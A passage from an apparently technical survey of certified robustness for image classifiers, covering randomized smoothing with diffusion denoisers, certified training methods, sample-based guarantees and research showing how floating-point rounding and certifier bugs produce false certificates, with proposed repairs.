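Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Diffusion models are trained to recover images from many levels of Gaussian noise, so they can already do the denoising that smoothing requires. The researchers only had to find the step in the model's noise schedule that matches σ and rescale the image accordingly, and they trained no models themselves for their ImageNet result.

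They ran the denoiser once per noisy copy, whereas image generation takes many steps. The standard many-step process adds fresh noise at each step and introduces details that were not in the original, which can change the picture's class. A later many-step method that adds no fresh noise raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.8 to 53.8 percent at σ = 1 for one classifier, but ran the denoiser 35 times per copy.

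Training on many noise levels explains part of the improvement over earlier denoisers. On CIFAR-10 at noise level σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 60.1 percent of images when the denoiser was trained only for that level, and 72.3 percent when it was trained on the full range.

### ImageNet results from 2018 to 2026

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, as collected by Carlini and colleagues. The columns are l2 distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each entry uses the best noise level for that distance, and the fourth row shows the best result from any specially trained network.

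| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | 16.0 | – | – | – |
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Separately trained denoiser, 2020 | 33.0 | 14.0 | – | – |
| Best specially trained network before mid-2022 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The diffusion denoiser improved the result at a radius of 0.5 by 14 percentage points, far more than chance could explain on the 1,000 images tested. At a radius of 3.0, where certificates require heavy noise, it was 10 points behind. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under such noise the denoiser adds content that was not in the original image, even when it runs for a single step.

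Some of the gain came from using a classifier trained on much more data than the ImageNet training set. Tests on CIFAR-10 measured the effect of extra data separately. At a distance of 0.5, a classifier with extra training data reached a certified accuracy of 63.0 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for one without. Briefly training the second classifier on denoised images raised its accuracy to 63.8 percent, so extra data helped but wasn't needed to reach that level.

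More noise allows larger certified radii but reduces accuracy. With the diffusion denoiser, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 82.8 percent at σ = 0.25, 77.1 percent at 0.5 and 60.0 percent at 1. At σ = 0.25 no image had a certified radius of 1.0, because the largest radius that could be certified with the 10,000 samples used was 0.80.

In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the same design, with a diffusion denoiser and the same type of classifier, at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 was 51.6 percent, lower than the 67.8 percent Carlini and colleagues had reported for this noise level. Ordinary accuracy was also lower, at 59.4 percent. A gap this large can't be due to chance with 2,048 test images, and its cause is unclear. The 2022 figures may therefore be hard to reproduce.

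Even the lower figures exceed LipNeXt's on ImageNet. At a distance of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, a much smaller network than LipNeXt, with 2,000 samples per image and obtained 56.1 percent, against LipNeXt's 41.2. At a distance of 1, smoothing reached 37 percent in 2019, against LipNeXt's 22.4. However, LipNeXt's certificates need only one run of the network and have no sampling error.

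### The limit for l-infinity

As with Lipschitz certificates, an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d for an input with d coordinates. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so the maximum l2 radius of 1.91 at σ = 0.5 becomes 0.0049 in l-infinity, little more than one of the 255 brightness steps. Researchers often test classifiers against changes of 8 steps per colour value. Certifying this would require an l2 radius of 12.2 and, with 100,000 samples, a σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white.

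Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that other noise distributions can't avoid this problem if each coordinate receives independent noise of the same kind. Their proof uses a base network whose output depends only on the sum of all coordinates. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, which varies by about σ√d. An attacker who adds e to every coordinate shifts the sum by e·d, so a change of about σ/√d per coordinate is enough to shift it by as much as the noise does. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, their bound rules out any certificate above 0.0091, or 2.3 brightness steps, while Gaussian noise achieves 0.003.

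Coordinating the noise across pixels doesn't help much either. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify l-infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that if a noise distribution guarantees a fixed l-infinity radius for every base network, its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99 percent of the coordinates. They concluded that smoothing can't guarantee an l-infinity radius much larger than the l2 radius divided by √d. Both results concern guarantees that hold for every base network, so a method that uses more information about a particular network could still do better.

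*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a limit on the l2 radius that contains a factor of 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. But the limit is also proportional to the typical length of the noise, which grows as √d for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, so the two factors cancel and the limit is about 5σ at any dimension. Cohen and colleagues expect l2 radii to grow with image resolution, because a picture with more pixels remains recognisable under stronger noise.

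### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

The main practical drawback is the number of times the network has to run. With the diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on a data-centre GPU, so a certificate with 100,000 samples takes about two minutes.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It reports a nearly tenfold speed-up and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. This approximation may be poor for noise as large as smoothing requires, so such a guarantee also has to cover the approximation error.

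Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed a larger saving that gives up the guarantee for each individual input. Their method, ProxC, replaces the full certificate with a cheap test, called a proxy. The proxy classifies one noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration carried out once for each radius r:

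1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind that the system will receive, none of them from the training set.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each image at radius r, and set aside the images that fail.
3. Add noise to each failed image once, and record the score that the proxy would use.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the failed images.

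Only the failed images matter for this choice, because an attacker can't change the prediction on an image with a valid certificate. The target in the experiments was a false-approval rate of 5 percent. Since an attacker may also move the input to raise its score, the calibration has to meet a stricter limit, which follows from the same formula as in the proof of the radius:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) - r/σ).

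With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7 percent for r = 0.14, 0.4 percent for r = 0.5 and 0.08 percent for r = 0.75. At r = 0.75 the method can't approve anything, because the calibration always counts one extra false approval as a safeguard, and with 500 images that alone amounts to 0.2 percent.

In operation, the program classifies 51 noisy copies, 50 to choose the class and one for the proxy, compared with 2,000 for the full certificate. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, as percentages of test images.

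| l2 radius | Certified, full method | Approved, proxy | Certified and correct, full method | Approved and correct, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 46.3 | 53.6 | 41.7 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 29.0 | 47.6 | 28.0 |

The program can also run the full certification whenever the proxy rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this took an average of 829 runs per image and accepted 72.4 percent of the images. That is more than the full method certifies, because the proxy also accepts some images that have no valid certificate.

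The proxy's guarantee is that an attacker can cause a false approval on at most 5 percent of inputs, averaged over future inputs, calibration sets and random noise. An approval proves nothing about the particular input, so it isn't a robustness certificate in the strict sense. The error rate can be much higher for a rare class, or for inputs an attacker has chosen because the proxy handles them badly. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the incoming images no longer resemble the calibration set. With a single calibration, the error rate can exceed the target by chance, and it measured 5.8 percent in one experiment without an attack.

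The 5 percent also refers to all inputs, including those that the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.5 the proxy approved 29 percent of images, so the guarantee would allow about one in six approvals to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was far lower, at 0.26 percent of all images, or about one approval in 110. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. It would be a poor basis for releasing a brake command, since the full certificate limits the risk of error to 0.1 percent for each input, even if an attacker chooses the input.

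## Training for certificates and scoring a whole classifier, from 2018

Bounds on the margin, like randomized smoothing, work much better on a network trained with certificates in mind. Ordinary training rewards correct scores on the training images but not on nearby inputs, so the resulting networks are "not robust by default" (DeepMind, 2019).

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging altered version that an attack can find. This makes a network harder to attack but hardly any easier to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained five networks this way. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 2/255 (every epsilon in this section is an l-infinity distance), one of them classified 72.4 percent of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Yet the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN,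 given 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten. Ten images are too few to rule out a certified share as high as 26 percent, but the result was the same for all five networks. A likely reason is that adversarial training leaves many more ReLUs uncertain than training on a bound does, as in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison.

### Training on the bound

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an image. If m_j is the margin over rival class j, the usual loss is

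log(1 + sum over j of e^(-m_j)),

which approaches zero as all the margins grow. A robust network needs a low loss everywhere in the epsilon ball. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point that an attack finds, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training puts guaranteed lower bounds on the margins into the formula, so the result may be too high but never too low.

Wong and Kolter did this with their dual bound J. Their method provably limits the worst-case loss on the training images. On new images, it flags every adversarial example within epsilon, since none can be certified, but it also flags some harmless images.

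In 2018 Gowal and colleagues trained on interval bounds instead. These are very loose on an ordinary network, but training can change the network until they fit. To see how, put an adjustable weight t on the second input of the small network, so that class B scores ReLU(x1 + t·x2) + ReLU(x1 - t·x2). The original network has t = 1. For any t between 0 and 1, B's highest score in the ball around the origin is 2 epsilon, so the true worst-case margin stays at 1 - 2 epsilon. The interval bound is

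1 - 2(1 + t) epsilon.

At epsilon = 0.3, the interval bound is -0.2 for t = 1 and 0.4 for t = 0. Training on the bound therefore pushes t towards zero, although the true worst-case margin at the origin stays the same. At t = 0 the bound is exact and certifies the full radius of 0.5, twice the radius it certifies at t = 1. However, the network's output no longer depends on x2. The original network assigned the point (0, 1.5) to class B and the new one assigns it to A, which lowers accuracy if B is correct.

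### Why looser bounds can train better

Melis and colleagues report that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds, which are closer to the true worst-case loss. One explanation, from research they cite, is that tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes them hard to optimise in small steps. For example, under CROWN's rule for the lower line, the slope switches from 1 to 0 if a neuron's range shifts from [-1, 1.01] to [-1.01, 1], and the margin bound can change abruptly. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights. Other work they cite found that interval training makes intervals fit the trained network more closely, as in the example with t, and that training methods without intervals do not.

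Training on intervals alone suppresses useful responses along with harmful ones, so later methods give intervals a smaller role. SABR (2022) computes them only over a small box around a point that an attack has found, and keeps the box inside the ball. In the original small network at epsilon = 0.3, the worst point is (0.3, 0). Intervals over a box of radius 0.03, placed as close to that point as the ball allows, give a margin of 0.34. This is close to the true 0.4, while intervals over the whole ball give -0.2.

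MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

(1 - α) · (loss at the attacked point) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

For the same network, the two losses are 0.51 and 0.80, so the mixture with α = 0.1 is 0.54. A third method, TAPS, trains the first part of the network with intervals and the second with attacks, so that the attacks' underestimate offsets some of the intervals' overestimate. None of these mixed losses is a guaranteed bound, but this doesn't affect the certificates, because a verifier issues them after training without relying on the loss.

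Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack part of MTL-IBP with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design. The student receives an attacked image and learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities for the clean one. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. If the teacher instead gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the target is a finite margin of log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes training smoother, though they measured only the resulting accuracy.

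The table shows ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, using figures that Melis and colleagues collected. CC-DIST is another distillation method, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
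| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

At the smaller epsilons, the newer methods improved both ordinary and certified accuracy. At 8/255, they raised ordinary accuracy by several points but certified accuracy by at most 0.6 points. SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1, reached 40.4 percent certified accuracy at that epsilon, so the plateau at about 35 percent may be specific to ReLU networks.

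### The price in accuracy

Comparing each AD-CERT student with its teacher gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by training for certificates. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell from 73.6 to 53.7 percent, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.0 to 36.7 percent. In return, the verifier certified 35.8 percent of images, so less than 1 percent withstood the attacks but had no proof. Someone who trusts AutoAttack would prefer the teacher, which is better on both measures. The student makes sense only if proof is worth losing 20 points of ordinary accuracy, for instance because a stronger attack might appear later. Ordinary accuracy fell less at 2/255, by 9.5 points, and on MNIST at 0.3, by 0.6 points.

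The weight α controls this trade-off. When Melis and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

Ladner and colleagues list results for six other MTL-IBP networks, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied for the 2026 verification competition. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers. For each network, alpha-beta-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. All results are percentages.

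| Test set and epsilon | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

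The first network's certified accuracy is 1.6 points above the MTL-IBP result in the previous table and 1 point above AD-CERT's. Differences in tuning and implementation can therefore affect certified accuracy more than the choice between these methods.

The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but either network could be the more robust. The true share of images classified correctly and robustly could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 percent for the wide network and from 66.0 to 72.6 percent for the narrower one. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, which would take 35 days if run one after another. Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can verify the results with a reasonable amount of computation.

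### From certified images to a classifier

Certified accuracy is measured on a sample of images. If the 10,000 test images are a random sample and nobody used them to choose the network, a result of 66.04 percent means that certified accuracy over all images from the same source is between about 65.1 and 67.0 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The result does not show whether any particular new image is robust, so that image needs its own certificate.

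The result also depends on chance during training. Le and Cao's results for ten networks that classify digits varied most at epsilon = 0.007, where the average certified share of 100 images was 54.3 percent and the best and worst networks were 83 percentage points apart. Results varied less for networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars. Their standard deviations were 4.9 to 6.3 points at five values of epsilon and 11.8 at a sixth, compared with 28.9 for the digit networks.

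Le and Cao compare the 11.8-point spread with the improvements of 2 to 10 points in the eleven papers they list. The 11.8 is the largest of six values, so it exaggerates the typical spread, but even a spread of 5 or 6 points would exceed several of those improvements. This weakens claims that one training method is better than another, though it doesn't invalidate any certificate, because each certificate concerns a particular network.

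A developer might train many copies of a network and keep the one with the most certificates. To test this, Le and Cao split their images into two halves of 50 and compared the networks' results on each. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For Mars it was as low as 0.31. This weak correlation is unsurprising, because sampling error with only 50 images can be about 7 points, as large as the differences between most of the Mars networks.

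All these networks were trained in the ordinary way, and results may vary much less with certified training. Melis and colleagues report two results for AD-CERT at 8/255 with the same training settings, 35.84 and 35.60 percent. They differ by only 0.24 points, but AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by only 0.32 points.

### The distribution of critical epsilons

Comparisons between networks also depend on the chosen epsilon. Instead of choosing one value, Bosman and colleagues estimated the critical epsilon of each image. They tested 12 ordinarily trained digit classifiers on up to 100 training and 100 test images each, using a complete verifier and a form of binary search that tests two values of epsilon at once. This took an average of 12 queries and nearly two hours per training image.

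The distributions show that the ranking of two networks can reverse as epsilon grows. At epsilon = 0.012, one network was robust on all the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93 percent. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49 percent and the second on 66 percent. The most fragile images also differed from network to network. The rank correlation of critical epsilons on test images averaged only 0.39 between pairs of networks.

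For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical epsilons were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between training and test images. They suggest that a log-normal distribution could describe a network's robustness on unseen images without slow checks on large numbers of them. But a sample of 100 contains few very fragile images, so the lower end of the distribution is mostly extrapolated. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution, and complete verification was too slow to give reliable distributions for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

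### A guarantee for future inputs

The Bosch patent application, *Method, Apparatus and Computer Program for generating robust automated learning systems*, gives a set of inputs one score, the smallest safe radius among them. This score is a guarantee for the inputs tested but not for new ones. In the small network, the inputs (0, 0) and (-1, 0) have critical epsilons of 0.5 and 1, so the score is 0.5, but a new input at (0.4, 0) has a critical epsilon of 0.1.

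More testing can't turn the minimum into a guarantee for every input, because inputs next to a decision boundary have critical epsilons close to zero. Every classifier that uses more than one class on a continuous range of inputs has such a boundary. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that a classifier robust at every input would have to give every input the same answer.

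The smallest radius in a random sample does support a weaker claim. If the smallest radius among 300 random inputs is 0.05, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of future inputs from the same source have a smaller radius. If at least 1 percent did, the chance that a random sample of 300 included none of them would be less than 5 percent.

Blohm and colleagues extend this reasoning to take account of the network's confidence, meaning the probability that it assigns to its predicted class. Their procedure works as follows:

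1. Draw a large random sample of inputs. For each, record the confidence and the distance to an adversarial example, as measured by a verifier or an attack.
2. For a confidence level c and a distance r, check whether any sampled input has a confidence of at least c but a distance below r.
3. If there is none, conclude that among all inputs with a confidence of at least c, the share with a distance below r is less than a/p.

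Here p is a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs that reach confidence c, and a depends on the sample size. To prove the result, Blohm and colleagues plot each input as a point, with distance on one axis and confidence on the other. The failures for any pair (c, r) occupy one corner of this plane, where confidence is high and distance is low. A large enough sample will very probably include a point from every such corner that contains at least a share a of all inputs. When it does, any corner with no sampled points contains a share smaller than a. Dividing a by p then gives an upper bound on the share of confident inputs that are failures.

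The plot has two dimensions for any network, so the sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, classes or weights. With a = 0.0001, p = 0.01 and a 1 percent risk that the guarantee fails, the procedure needs 989,534 inputs and limits the share of exceptions to 1 percent. It needs far more than 300 inputs because the guarantee covers every pair (c, r) at once, including confidence levels that only 1 percent of inputs reach.

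The sample must come from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will receive. If the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions by up to D, the limit becomes (a + D)/(p - D). With the values above, D = 0.001 raises the limit from 1 to 12 percent, and D = 0.005 makes it useless. Like the proxy certificates in the previous section, the guarantee also covers an average over inputs, so an attacker who can choose which image to alter may pick an exception.

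An attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so a guarantee based on distances found by an attack only limits how often that attack succeeds at short range. A better attack might succeed more often. A sound verifier doesn't overestimate the distance, so a guarantee based on its results applies to any attack.

Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks, using validation images with added noise as a stand-in for fresh random inputs. Results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials. Many of the 19 failures involved a few splits of the data, which suggests the noisy images did not quite match the test images. They tested the largest network, with 9.5 million weights, only with an attack. Of the 80 trials that used proven bounds, 78 were consistent with the guarantee, but these trials covered only digit classifiers, and the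 larger of the two designs took about four hours per trial.

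## Certificates that turned out to be false, from 2020

The guarantees in the earlier sections are theorems about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. A computer stores only a fixed number of digits for each value and rounds after almost every operation. The network that runs on a device therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the theorem, and the program that issues the certificate also makes rounding errors. From 2020, researchers used both kinds of error to find adversarial examples inside certified balls. Others found ordinary programming mistakes in certifiers, some of which were far more serious than rounding errors.

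### Rounding and the order of operations

Networks usually run in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation that keeps a limited number of leading digits and a scale. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, so rounding can change a result by up to one part in 17 million.

Errors of this size usually do no harm, but they can grow. In the small network from the first section, class A always scores 1. If its designer computes that score by adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000, the result is still 1 in exact arithmetic, and an exact verifier still certifies the origin up to 0.5. But near 100 million the 32-bit format can only store numbers that are 8 apart, so the sum 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000 and A scores 0. At (0.1, 0) class B scores 0.2 and wins, so a certificate for epsilon = 0.3 is false.

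If the program does the subtraction first and adds the 1 last, A scores 1 and the certificate is true. In the 64-bit format, either order gives 1. Whether the certificate holds therefore depends on how the program does the arithmetic, which the weights don't determine. Graphics processors and software libraries add up long sums in different orders, and some compute convolutions by a different formula to save time. A developer may also certify a network in 64 bits and then run it on a chip that uses 16.

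### Inputs on the edge of certification

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had built on mixed-integer programming. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and left both unchanged during the attack. Starting from a test image that the verifier had certified, they proceeded as follows:

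1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the ball with the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of that input. Keep each change that lowers the margin when the network actually runs, and never leave the ball.

They tried this on 32 images from each data set and five convolution implementations from the PyTorch library. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. In 18 of these the third step was unnecessary, because the running network already misclassified the input from the second step. The most vulnerable implementation used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and failed in 32 of 64 cases. The other four failed in 8 to 18 cases each.

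The darkened images were chosen because they had almost no margin, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary photographs. CROWN, a looser method, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions, because its bounds fall well below the true margin, which also leaves room for small errors.

That protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose highest possible input is zero in exact arithmetic, so CROWN proved that the neuron was always off. When the network ran, rounding pushed the input slightly above zero, and the network's decision changed in all five implementations.

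An obvious repair is to verify a slightly larger ball than the certificate states, for instance 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has proved that the difference covers the error, and a network's designer can scale the scores to make the error larger. They discuss three sounder options:

- Exact fractions remove rounding from the verifier, but would probably be very slow. The network would also have to run in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.
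- Directed rounding, which always rounds a lower bound down and an upper bound up, costs less. The result holds only for the implementation whose errors the verifier has modelled, and a switch to Winograd convolution could invalidate it.
- Quantisation restricts weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, large enough for a final rounding to remove all numerical error. The network and the verifier then agree exactly, but researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks.

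### Networks built to fool a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, attacked the same program with a neuron much like the altered score above. The neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it and adds 1. The attacker runs the network in an order that preserves the 1. The verifier passes the problem to a commercial or open-source solver, which rearranges the arithmetic in ways that users can't control, and the 1 disappears. The neuron therefore acts as a switch that works when the network runs but is permanently off in the verifier's calculations.

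The researchers tested 500 values of one parameter with 17 sizes of the huge weight, from 2^54 to 2^70. All three solvers gave the wrong answer every time. Because a weight that large is easy to notice, the researchers also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. For 2^54, the individual weights then average about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. All three solvers still gave wrong answers in at least 92 percent of cases at 2^54 and in every case at larger sizes.

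They then added the switch to one of Wong and Kolter's digit classifiers as a backdoor. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. At epsilon = 0.1 an attacker can always brighten that pixel enough, so the true worst-case error is 100 percent. The verifier reported 4.38 percent, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

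Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification, so that the two huge numbers no longer cancel. In about half of attempts this permanently disables the backdoor, and in the rest the verifier can detect it. In one altered network, the verifier detected the backdoor on 98.3 percent of the test images. The change does not measurably reduce accuracy, but the approval has to apply to the altered network, or the check has to be repeated with new random changes. It also stops only this attack, and the researchers expect others to exist.

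The environment in which a network runs can also trigger a backdoor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* describes backdoors by Szász and colleagues that respond to the order of summation or the precision of the arithmetic. A network with such a backdoor can pass every test on the certifier's machine and misbehave on the customer's, without any unusual input. Modelling one machine's rounding faithfully doesn't prevent this, so the certificate has to cover every environment in which the network may run, or specify those for which it holds.

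### Radii that come out slightly too large

Rounding can also cause an error in the last step, calculating the radius. For a linear classifier with two classes, the exact safe distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. If a program rounds this quotient up, the certified ball reaches just past the decision boundary.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples in that sliver. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the certified distance, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point vectors. They judged success by two tests. The lenient test measures the size of the change with ordinary arithmetic, which may round it down, and the strict test uses a guaranteed upper bound.

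On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack succeeded about 50 percent of the time by the lenient test and 5 percent by the strict one. The researchers also trained 45 linear classifiers, each to tell two digits apart. The attack's highest success rate on any of these was 23 percent by the lenient test and 0.16 percent by the strict one. Most of the apparent violations therefore came from rounding in measuring the attack, though some were real.

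For neural networks they used only the lenient test. They first found an adversarial example and then asked a verifier to certify a ball of exactly that size:

| Verifier and network | Adversarial examples tried | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-CROWN, one hidden neuron | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer program, 100 hidden neurons | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |
| Mixed-integer program, 100 hidden neurons, positive weights | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |

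They also report success rates of up to 21 percent against randomized smoothing on MNIST, where the stated risk of a false certificate was 0.1 percent.

In these failures, the certified radius was too large by a tiny amount, in one case in the 13th decimal place. Jin and colleagues warn against correcting for this by subtracting a small constant, because the error depends on the network and the input. In a constructed example, the error reached about 1,000 on a radius of about 30 quadrillion. The relative error was still minute, but no fixed allowance would be safe for every classifier.

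Jin and colleagues repair the certifier with rounded interval arithmetic. The program calculates the radius using intervals, always rounding their ends outwards, and reports the lower end. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success to zero by both tests. They did not try it on neural networks. It guards against rounding errors only in the certifier's calculation, so the network can still round differently at a nearby input.

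### A verified certifier and its counterexamples

Lipschitz certifiers are short programs, so checking every line is feasible. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports two bugs and a rounding flaw in a certifier published by Leino and colleagues.

The first bug made the program compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small when a layer had small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the next, which hardly affects the network's behaviour. The certifier then reported 98.42 percent certified accuracy at an l2 distance of 1.58, but an attack succeeded within that distance on 8,682 of the certified test images. Rounding attacks on unaltered networks have succeeded on far fewer certified images.

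The second bug made the program certify any input whose class scores were all equal, at every epsilon, even though such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. The rounding flaw gave networks with very small weights a Lipschitz constant of zero, which would make every certified radius infinite.

The method itself also had a weakness, because the program estimated the norm of each weight matrix by power iteration. These estimates approach the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small.

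Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. Its estimates of the norms start too high and come down towards the true values, and it calculates with exact fractions. This is slow. Computing the norms for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network takes tens of hours, though it only has to be done once per network.

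Even this certifier issued false certificates, because its proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray, one of its creators, showed this in 2026 in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. A search near the decision boundary stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each of three networks. Rounding might have been harmless, since a global Lipschitz constant usually understates the safe distance by a wide margin. The certified radii were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice.

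Murray then searched at the usual radii, using only ordinary test images and altered images with valid 8-bit pixel values, and found no false certificates. Rounding may therefore be a minor danger at those radii for networks trained in good faith, though a failed search doesn't prove it.

The result changed when an adversary controlled the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 test images at an l2 distance of 0.3, and at least 24 were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 percent of those issued.

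A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as it runs has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray's repair keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds two allowances. A certificate now requires

margin as computed > L · epsilon + E(x) + E(ball),

where E(x) limits the rounding error in the margin at the input itself and E(ball) limits it at every other input in the ball. The program derives both from the sizes of the weights and the input, and also checks that no number can become too large to store. The allowances hold for any order of summation, but not for every shortcut that specialised hardware takes.

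The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for networks running in 32 bits. The last column uses extra measurements from a 64-bit run to reduce the allowances.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding allowances | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
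| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |

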